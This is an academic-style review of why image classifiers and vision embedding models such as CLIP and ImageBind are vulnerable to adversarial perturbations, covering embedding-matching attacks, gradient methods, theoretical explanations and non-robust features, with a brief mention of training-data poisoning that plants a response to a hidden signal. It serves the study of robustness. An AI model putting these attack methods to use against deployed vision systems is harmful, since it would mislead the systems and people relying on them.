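Most current vision models are larger than these networks, and many have a different design. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and repeatedly combines information from them. CLIP, a widely used system, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors, called embeddings. Other systems use the image embedding, so an attacker who controls it can mislead all of them.

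In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) attacked ImageBind, which places images, text and sound in one shared space and uses a CLIP-type transformer with 630 million parameters. They used ordinary gradient descent to change one photograph until its 1,024-number embedding matched another's. The pixel changes were so small that they had to be multiplied by 50 to be displayed. They report the same result for every image they tried and for other transformers, including BEiT, Swin and DeiT, but they give examples rather than a success rate at a fixed perturbation size.

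Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) report those figures in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*. They paired 100 photographs with randomly chosen labels and used projected gradient descent to bring each photograph's embedding close to its label's. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Image and text | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: classified as the text | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: classified as the text |
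|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph with its true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Photograph with a random label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Same, after attack with ε = 1/255 | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Same, after attack with ε = 4/255 | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Same, after attack with ε = 16/255 | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

Changing each pixel value by one step was enough to bring a photograph closer to a random label than a genuine photograph of the labelled thing normally is. This is partly because genuine photographs and their labels have a similarity of only 0.29, but at ε = 16/255 the attack reached 0.96, which is near the maximum. The attack remains a concern, and *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) proposes a defence against it.

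Attackers can also disturb the layers before the embedding. The attack in *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) turns the activations for each patch in an intermediate layer of CLIP away from their original direction, but not towards any particular target.

More recently, Asperti (2026) found in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* that paintings by people and by image generators separate along the two directions in which the embeddings of a mixed collection vary most. He then altered four AI-generated paintings to move them along the first direction, changing no pixel value by more than about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. One painting moved from 0.03 to 0.43 in that direction, a large shift compared with the spread of the collection. It also moved from −0.35 to −0.08 in the second direction, which the objective did not constrain. An attacker who wants to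 change the embedding in only one direction therefore has to include the others in the objective.

### Why so many units can move at once

The gradient of one unit's activation shows how to move that unit. To move a whole layer, an attacker needs the gradients of all its units, stacked as the rows of a matrix J called the Jacobian. The entry in row j and column i is the rate at which unit j's activation changes with pixel value i. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the layer's activations h is approximately

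Δh ≈ Jδ.

Suppose the attacker wants a particular Δh. If there are more pixel values than units and no row of J is a combination of the others, infinitely many perturbations give that Δh in this approximation. The one with the smallest L2 norm is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δh.

Multiplying δ by J gives JJᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Δh = Δh, so δ is a solution. It is also the shortest one. Any other solution equals δ + v for some nonzero v with Jv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every row of J. Since δ is a weighted sum of those rows, v is perpendicular to δ too, and adding it makes the perturbation longer.

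Take two units that read six pixel values, with rows (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). The attacker wants to raise the first unit by 1 and lower the second by 1, although they share two of their inputs. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the rows with each other. Each row times itself gives 4, and the two rows times each other give 2, so JJᵀ has rows (4, 2) and (2, 4).
2. Solve JJᵀw = (1, −1). The solution is w = (0.5, −0.5), because 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.
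3. Add the rows of J with these weights: δ = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, −0.5).

The shared inputs stay the same, and each unit's value changes through the inputs that only it reads. A change of 0.5 is half the range of a pixel, so anyone would notice it.

If each input is repeated 100 times, there are 600 pixel values, and each unit takes 400 of them as inputs with weight 1. The entries of JJᵀ become 400 and 200, and w becomes (0.005, −0.005). No pixel value changes by more than 0.005, which is just over one step on a 255-step scale. The first unit still rises by 1, because 200 of its inputs each rise by 0.005.

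This gain depends on the weights staying the same size as the number of inputs grows. If each weight shrinks to 0.1, so that the rows keep their original length, the largest change is 0.05. If each shrinks to 0.01, so that the unit in effect averages its copies, the largest change is 0.5 again and the extra pixels produce no gain.

For ImageBind, J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which the image can change while the embedding, to a first approximation, stays the same. Salman and colleagues measured how fast the embedding changes in different directions. It changed about 100 times as fast in the directions their attack used as in random ones, and about 10,000 times as fast as in directions predicted from J to have no effect. This is why random noise does little damage at sizes where a calculated perturbation does a lot.

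The formula is a local approximation around one image. To test how well it works farther away, Sabour and colleagues optimised the perturbation on a linear approximation of CaffeNet at the source image. In the real network, the distance between the resulting activations and the guide's never fell below 80% of its original value. The full method, which recalculates the gradient as the image changes, reduced the distance to 50% or less in every layer they tested from Conv2 upwards. The Jacobian therefore explains why a small step can change many units at once, but a feature adversary needs many such steps, each based on a new Jacobian. In ImageBind, the embedding changed roughly linearly from the original image to the altered one, so the approximation may hold over longer distances in some networks.

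The Jacobian at the end of an attack can also differ from the one at the start. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses the same approximation to argue that small random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, and calls attacked images "falsely stable".

### The limits of control

Researchers sometimes say that an attacker can produce arbitrary activations, but several things limit this.

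Some target activations are impossible for any image to produce. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no image can give a unit an activation of −1 after the ReLU. Rozsa and colleagues took their activations from before the ReLU. The limit is even stricter in a layer with more values than the image. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values and Conv2 has 186,624, so images can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of activations in Conv2.

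Other targets are possible in principle but require too large a change to the input. Suppose two units have the nearly identical weight rows (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.1, 0). Raising both units by 1 takes an increase of 0.25 in each of the first four inputs. Only the fifth input affects the two units differently, and its weight in the second unit is just 0.1. Raising the first unit by 1 while lowering the second by 1 therefore requires the fifth input to fall by 20, which is impossible for a pixel value between 0 and 1.

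The first layer has an exact limit. By the same reasoning as for the fast gradient sign method, a perturbation can change the output of a filter with weights w₁ to wₙ, before the ReLU, by at most

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights. If their absolute values average 0.1, they add up to 7.5, so a perturbation with ε = 8/255 can shift the filter's output by at most 0.24. If the output varies over a range of 5 across natural images, that shift is less than a twentieth of the range. Neighbouring filters also share input pixels, and the perturbation that changes one filter's output most is usually not the one that changes another's most.

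Later layers add up many such changes, so their limits are much looser. This fits the results for CaffeNet, where perturbations of the same maximum size brought FC7 far closer to the guide than they brought Conv2.

The number of values in each layer only partly explains the difference. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) proposes that control depends on the ratio between the number of values the attacker can change and the number that have to come out right, and reports that language models follow this pattern. CaffeNet follows it only loosely. Norm2 has less than a quarter as many values as Conv2, but the attack got no closer to the guide at Norm2. The third convolutional layer has 1.5 times as many values as Norm2, yet the attack got closer there. How the layers transform the image evidently matters too.

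### Fooling images

All these limits are tighter because the result has to look like a given photograph. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) dropped that requirement and searched for any image that a network would classify with high confidence. The search mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best image found so far for each class, randomly changes copies, and replaces the current best whenever a copy scores higher. People could not recognise the predicted objects in the resulting images, which the paper calls fooling images.

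On MNIST, a search that started from random pixels took fewer than 50 rounds to find images of every digit that the network classified with 99.99% confidence, and these images still looked like static. ImageNet was harder: after 20,000 rounds of changing pixels independently, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The search worked much better when a small formula drew the whole image, a method that favours symmetry and repeated patterns. The median then reached 88.11% in 5,000 rounds, similar to the network's confidence on natural photographs.

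These patterned images often contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. Many repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that an image needs only the features that distinguish its class from others, not all the features typical of the class. They also suggested that the network had learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects, since real photographs seldom contain dozens of copies of the same part.

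Some fooling images also received at least 99.99% confidence from a second network, so not all of them depended on the details of one set of weights. Adding fooling images to the MNIST training set as an eleventh class enabled the retrained network to recognise those images, but evolution produced new ones that fooled it, and this continued over many rounds of retraining.

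## Why are tiny changes to many pixels enough?

The Jacobian shows that thousands of small pixel changes can add up to a large change inside a network, but it does not explain why the total is large enough to matter even in networks that classify ordinary images well and tolerate heavy random noise.

### Adding up small changes

Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation on a single weighted sum of n inputs. As with a first-layer filter, an attacker raises the sum most by giving every input a change of ε with the same sign as its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, these aligned changes add up to

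εmn.

No pixel value changes by more than ε, however many there are, but the effect on the sum grows with n.

Take a colour image with n = 150,528 values, let every weight be either 0.01 or −0.01, and set ε to 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The aligned change is

(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs of the shifts are random, about half of them raise the sum and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical size of what remains is

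εm√n = (1/255) × 0.01 × 388 ≈ 0.015.

An aligned change has √n, or 388, times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. To match an aligned change of one step per value, random noise would have to shift each value by 388 steps, but the full range of a pixel value is only 255 steps. This is why a network can still classify a picture correctly when noise makes it hard for people to read, yet fail when the picture is changed in a way nobody can see.

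Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network, though not a single sum, behaves enough like one for tiny changes to add up in the same way. Designers choose units such as ReLU because they are linear over most of their range, which makes networks easier to train. The team moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and plotted the ten class scores as ε grew. The scores followed a few straight segments, and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. In this example at least, adversarial images fill long stretches of a line. Szegedy and colleagues had instead pictured them as isolated points, comparing them to the rational numbers.

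The argument also implies that training on random noise should give little protection, since the noise hardly affects the sums. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with maxout networks. A network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. The error rate was 86.2% for a network trained with each pixel randomly shifted by +ε or −ε, and 90.4% for one trained with noise spread evenly between those limits.

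Linearity might also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools others. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, changing an image in the same direction will raise the loss in all of them. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a much less linear model, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored pattern.

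### What the sum leaves out

A change of 5.9 matters only if the sums for different classes are close together. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the gap between classes can also grow with n. If two classes differed by 0.5 in every pixel value, always in the direction of the weight, their sums would differ by 0.5 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 753, and a change of 5.9 would be negligible.

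One experiment tested whether smaller changes per pixel are enough to fool a classifier when an image has more pixels. MNIST images of 3s and 7s were enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, with the new pixels filled in by interpolation and a little noise added. A linear classifier had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by √n, where n is the number of pixels, gives a typical change per pixel of 0.164 for the small images and 0.155 for the large ones, so having 50 times as many pixels made almost no difference to the change needed in each.

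They also built a linear problem with 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random static, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave the left half almost no weight and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient has to turn the whole right half from black to grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes.

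This objection doesn't affect the comparison with random noise, because the factor of √n doesn't depend on the gap between the classes. But it does show that even when a linear classifier has many inputs, a successful perturbation may be perceptible.

More recent evidence suggests that image size does matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. At higher resolutions, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate, even against networks designed to be robust. The extra distortion needed to target a chosen class also shrank. These results are consistent with those for enlarged digits, because interpolation adds pixels without adding detail, whereas a larger photograph contains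 fine patterns that the smaller version lacks. The team left open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry and its interaction with the data or the design of the networks.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is about the decision boundary, the set of images for which a classifier scores two classes equally. Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier's sensitivity to changes in the directions where images hardly vary has almost no effect on its accuracy, so test results don't reveal it.

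Suppose a classifier with two inputs chooses a class by the sign of the score x₁ − 0.5, and x₂ is 0 in every natural image, like the corner pixel of an MNIST digit. Adding 30x₂ to the score doesn't change the classifier's answer on any natural image. For example, the image (0.2, 0) has a score of −0.3 with or without the extra term. To change the original classifier's answer on this image, x₁ must rise by more than 0.3, but the altered classifier's answer also changes if x₂ rises by slightly more than 0.01. The extra term tilts the boundary so that it passes very close to the data.

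Tilting the boundary can change very few answers even if the data vary slightly in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin calculated that, for normally distributed data with a variance in one direction that is a millionth of the variance in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers.

They proposed that boundaries tilt when a classifier overfits, using accidental details to get odd training images right. To test this, they replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with static. They measured tilt as the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. With regularisation, which stops a classifier from fitting individual images too closely, the angle was about 3°. Without it, the classifier got every training image right, but the angle rose to 87° and barely visible noise could change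 its answers. On MNIST 3s and 7s, the angle ranged from 4° under the strongest regularisation to 83° under the weakest.

However, an accurate classifier can still be vulnerable. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the MNIST pixels to have equal variance, the most accurate setting had a test error of only 1.2%, but the angle was over 85°. Rescaling had magnified pixels that rarely change, so regularisation no longer discouraged the classifier from relying on them.

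Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (*Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*, 2018) produced the same effect in a small neural network that reads house numbers. They edited the first layer's weights to make the network highly sensitive to 32 directions in which the training images barely vary. Accuracy stayed at 92.0%, but the median L2 size of a successful perturbation fell from 1.5 to 0.067. Tampering with as little as 0.1% of the training data also made leading CIFAR-10 networks respond to an imperceptible signal that the researchers chose.

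These experiments show that tilting can make an accurate network extremely fragile and that networks readily learn from faint signals, but not that ordinary training tilts boundaries in this way. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesised that it does, and admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks well enough to test this. Tilting also doesn't easily explain transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected that overfitting would not lead separately trained networks to make the same mistakes. Networks trained on different photographs may share the same low-variance directions, but accidental details in their training images should tilt their boundaries in different ways.

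### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an explanation for how ordinary training brings the boundary close to the data. It starts from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.

Imagine a flat sheet floating in a cube, with clusters of red and blue points on it. One might expect a trained network to separate the colours with vertical walls. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on data like this, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the red clusters and rising just above the blue ones. They describe two phases of training:

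1. In the clinging phase, the boundary quickly moves close to the sheet. Each misclassified point pulls the boundary towards it, and the shortest route is usually perpendicular to the sheet.
2. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow dents that put each cluster on the correct side. A score that changes steeply off the sheet lets the dents stay shallow, which makes the training data easier to fit.

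An adversarial perturbation is then a short step off the sheet and across the boundary. This would explain why the perturbation looks like noise, since it does not move the image towards real pictures of the other class.

For real images, the team approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of k numbers and reconstructs it. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks restricted to directions along the manifold made meaningful changes, such as painting a plane to look like a bird, but these changes had to be several times as large as those in unrestricted attacks. Attacks restricted to directions off the manifold needed changes only 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks did.

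| Dataset | Image dimensions (n) | Manifold dimensions (k) | √(n/k) | Length of an ordinary perturbation relative to its part along the manifold | Distance needed along the manifold relative to an ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 16 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks, as the √(n/k) column shows. A random vector spreads its squared length evenly over all n dimensions, so it is about √(n/k) times as long as its part along any k of them. In a linear model with a randomly oriented boundary, an attack restricted to k dimensions would also need to go about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one. Only the CIFAR-10 results exceed this baseline. On MNIST and ImageNet, the networks were more sensitive along the manifold than the baseline predicts. The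 results therefore fit the fact that most directions lead off the manifold, but they give little support to the claim that training makes networks especially sensitive to those directions.

The autoencoder also approximates the manifold only roughly. Its reconstructions of ImageNet pictures differed from the originals by an average L2 distance of 38.8, while the perturbations were only about 0.15 long. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) calls the off-manifold idea very hard to test on natural images for similar reasons, and notes that defences based on it have a poor record. But it cites an experiment on artificial data with a known manifold, in which most adversarial examples were off the manifold.

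Leaving the manifold does not seem essential, since *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than off-manifold attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines on- and off-manifold directions by how much the data varies along them, which brings the account closer to boundary tilting. Shamir and colleagues left transfer as an open problem but hoped that the shared shape of the manifold would help explain it.

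In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how many dimensions are filled by the images that a network accepts as members of a class. They generated these images by starting from random static and following the gradient until the network was at least 90% confident in the class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class filled 10 to 20. If the accepted images fill nearly all of the space, some of them will be close to any photograph. Across 18 networks, those whose classes filled fewer dimensions were more robust.

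This description is useful, but a high dimension count may be another sign that small changes are enough, rather than an explanation of why they are. The starting images are static, which fills every dimension. If a short path leads from each of them to the target class, the images at the ends of those paths will fill nearly every dimension too.

### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that even untrained convolutional networks can be fooled by small changes to their input. They considered a fixed input with values between -1 and 1, and a network whose weights are drawn at random from the bell-shaped distribution commonly used to initialise networks. With a probability of at least 95%, changing the input by a single gradient step flips the network's choice between two classes. The L2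 length of this step stays below a constant that does not depend on the size of the image.

The core of the proof takes four steps:

1. The output is probably no larger than some constant a, so the attacker only has to change it by slightly more than a.
2. The gradient probably has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at or above 2C/3.
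4. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a.

If 150,528 pixel values of 0.5 are multiplied by random weights of ±0.01 and added up, most of the terms cancel out, and the sum is typically only about 0.01 × √150,528 × 0.5 ≈ 1.9 in size. Changing each value by 1/255, in a direction chosen according to the sign of its weight, can shift the sum by 5.9, which is more than enough to flip its sign. Tanay and Griffin's objection assumes that the weights line up with the difference between the classes, but random weights do not.

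The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a large enough image and layers that don't widen too much from one to the next. It also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for ReLU. Earlier papers had proved comparable results for fully connected ReLU networks.

A network can therefore be fragile before it has learned anything. This fits the finding by Sabour and colleagues that perturbations could also control the last hidden layer of an untrained network. But an untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so it is less surprising that they are easy to change. Training changes the weights to separate the classes, and the theorem does not cover how this affects the network's fragility.

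### Any classifier of all possible images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, proved a limit on how robust any image classifier can be. The limit applies to every class that contains at most half of the s by s pixel images a computer can store, and no more than one class can be larger than that. For any positive number c, changing at most 2 + cs pixels is enough to move all but a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the class's images into another class. With s = 224 and c = 1.5, changing at most 338 of the 50,176 pixels is enough for at least 97.8% of the images.

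A simple classifier shows where the limit comes from. Suppose every pixel is black or white, and the classifier tests whether more than half are white. In a random 224-by-224 image, the number of white pixels has a standard deviation of 112, so about 95% of images are within 224 pixels of an even split. Changing 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the total, can therefore reverse the classifier's answer for most images. Dai and Gifford used a classifier of this kind to prove that no universal limit can be much tighter than theirs.

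In the general proof, two images are neighbours if they differ in one place. Repeatedly adding neighbours to any set of at most half of all images makes the set grow very quickly. Few images in a class of that size can therefore be far from its edge, because otherwise the images around them would outnumber the whole class.

The 338 pixels may change by any amount, which is different from a faint change to every pixel. A second version of the theorem limits the L2 norm of the change instead. For colour images with 256 levels per value, it gives a distance of about 6 for the same 97.8%, which is equivalent to changing every value by roughly four steps out of 255.

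Although the theorem is general, it explains little about neural networks. It concerns all possible images, almost all of which look like static, so it could hold for a classifier that isn't fragile on any photograph. It also applies to people, so it cannot explain why networks fail on images that people recognise easily. Dai and Gifford imagine someone labelling images on a screen and leaving meaningless ones unlabelled. If at least half of all possible images get no label, the theorem applies to the class of labelled images, and small changes can make most of them meaningless. They give line drawings as an example of how changing a few pixels can add or remove meaning.

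Other inevitability theorems make assumptions about the images that a classifier will actually meet. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues review one by Shafahi and colleagues, in which images of a class are spread over the cube of possible pixel values with a density of at most U. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class, the probability that one of its images is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of another class is at least

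1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

For perfectly even spreading, U = 1, and a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3% of images. But if the class fits into a millionth of the cube, U is at least a million, and at that distance the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of the space occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. The theorem's main assumption therefore fails for real images, and robust classifiers may be possible, even though the team's own attacks became easier at higher resolution.

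### Stable under noise, open to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, turned the contrast between noise and attacks into theorems. The simplest concerns one image at an L2 distance ε from a flat boundary. If one adds noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ, with δ at least as large as ε, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

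½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072), random noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary crosses the boundary at most about once in ten million tries.

To show that high accuracy can coexist with fragility, Sutton and colleagues then modelled two classes as balls of radius 1 whose centres are 2ε apart. In the simplest case, images are spread evenly within each ball, and the classifier divides the space halfway between the centres. With ε = 0.05, the balls seem to overlap almost completely. In 10,000 dimensions, however, nearly all of a ball's volume lies very close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every image is about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side. The formulas then give three results:

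- The classifier is right at least 99.9998% of the time.
- A perturbation of length 0.1 can fool it on at least 99.9998% of images.
- Random noise from a ball of radius 0.1 causes an error at most about 0.003% of the time.

Similar results hold for less regular distributions and moderately curved boundaries. In the two-ball model, a perturbation that moves one image well past the boundary will almost certainly move other images of the same class across it too.

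A small gap between the image and the boundary protects against random noise, so testing with noise alone doesn't reveal the classifier's weakness to tiny chosen changes. When Sutton and colleagues modelled the classes without a gap, as two half-balls touching along their flat faces, random noise changed a roughly constant share of answers regardless of the number of dimensions.

They checked the predictions on real networks by finding an adversarial perturbation for each image and trying 2,000 random ones up to ten times as long. A gradient attack fooled ResNet-50 on 94.2% of ImageNet images, and random noise changed the answer for 2.5% of the images the attack had fooled. For small networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes, noise up to five times as long changed the answer for 2.6% of the vulnerable images, and noise up to ten times as long changed it for 40.6%.

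The general pattern matches the theory, but noise changed many more CIFAR-10 answers than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. By that formula, 2,000 tries at ten times the length should have succeeded for about one image in 5,000. Either the real boundaries curve towards the images, or the attack missed smaller changes that would cross them. Training on random noise barely reduced vulnerability and considerably lowered accuracy.

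The theorems assume that the distance to the boundary is small. In the two-ball model, it has to be small because the classes are so close together, so even the best possible classifier is fragile. Photographs of cats and planes don't look that similar to people, so the model cannot explain why a trained network's boundary is so close to them.

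## Are the perturbations noise, or signals that people ignore?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations, which look like static to people, often contain real information about the classes. On their account, ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but go unnoticed by people. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with the visible ones, and an attacker only has to replace the faint patterns of one class with those of another. This would explain why a trained network's decision boundary can lie so close to photographs that look nothing like the class on the other side.

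### Useful but fragile patterns

The formal definitions cover a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Writing E for the average over images and their labels, Ilyas and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
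- It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image, so that E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- It is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label on ordinary images, but the attacker can make the second average negative.

A made-up problem with two inputs shows why training would favour a fragile feature. Within each class, the inputs are independent and normally distributed. The first has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second has means of +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The attacker can change the inputs by an L2 distance of up to 0.15.

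| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the label | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Same, under attack | 0.60 | −0.45 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that uses only this input | 84% | 98% |

The most accurate classifier weights each input by its class average divided by its variance, so it predicts the class from the sign of x₁ + 40x₂. It is right 98.7% of the time on ordinary data but only 33% under attack. A classifier that ignores x₂ is right 84% of the time on ordinary data, and the attack lowers this only to 80%.

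Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also depended on a direction in which images barely vary, but that direction was no help in predicting the class. Here the faint input is the better predictor, and ignoring it reduces accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues analysed problems of this type in any number of dimensions. They showed that adversarial training has the same effect as overestimating how much each input varies. The overestimate matters most for inputs that hardly vary, so the classifier gives them less weight.

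In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) found a flaw in the definitions while looking for fragile features in CIFAR-10's images of trucks and frogs. When he broke the images down into basic patterns of pixel variation, the finely detailed patterns were less robust and less useful than the others, and no single pattern was both fragile and clearly useful. Adding up many weak, fragile patterns produced a feature that was both. Mixing a robust, useful pattern with a fragile, useless one produced one too, so a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even though its fragile part contains no information. The case for non-robust features therefore rests more on two experiments than on the definitions.

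### A training set without fragile patterns

If fragile patterns in the images make networks vulnerable, then removing those patterns should produce a more robust network, even with ordinary training. Nobody can list the patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Take a training image x and a second training image chosen at random.
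3. Change the second image by gradient descent until its activations in the last hidden layer match those of x.
4. Give the result x's label.
5. Repeat this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the results in the ordinary way.

The third step has the same objective as a feature adversary but doesn't limit how much the pixels may change. It copies whatever the robust network uses into the new image. Any other patterns come from the random starting image, so they shouldn't predict the label. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

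The robust network's activations matched only once the image looked like x. A faint change was enough to match the standard network's activations, so those images still looked like the random starting picture.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at L2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
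| Ordinary training, images from the robust filter | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images from the standard filter | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

An L2 budget of 0.5 is equivalent to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.3 steps out of 255. At a budget of 0.25, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the vulnerability must depend partly on the training data.

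Later tests suggest that the filter leaves some fragile patterns in. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used AutoAttack to test networks trained on the filtered images. Robust accuracy was about 19% at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, but only about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. It also depended heavily on the training recipe, and the L2 figure fell to about 8% without the usual random flips and crops. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured 2.0% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, and concluded that the filtered images still contain non-robust features.

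### Learning cats from pictures of birds

The second experiment asks whether the fragile patterns are enough to learn from on their own. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Train a standard network.
2. For each training image, pick a target class. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class on the list, so birds become cats and cats become deer.
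3. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, to make the network return the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "insect".

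| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. A person who learned from that training set would call every cat a deer and get every test image wrong. The new network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Its training images labelled "cat" were all birds, faintly altered so that another network would classify them as cats, yet it could often identify real cats. It gave the answers a person would have learned, such as "deer" for a cat, on only 16.2% of images.

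The new network's success on the test means that the perturbations towards "cat" share some pattern with real photographs of cats. If they had only exploited quirks in the first network's weights, the new network would have learned to detect those quirks, and it would have failed the test because clean photographs of cats wouldn't contain them.

The team repeated the experiment with perturbations made against a robust network. These had the same size limit as before and rarely fooled that network. This time the new network learned from the visible content, giving the shifted label on 65.5% of test images and the correct one on 5.8%.

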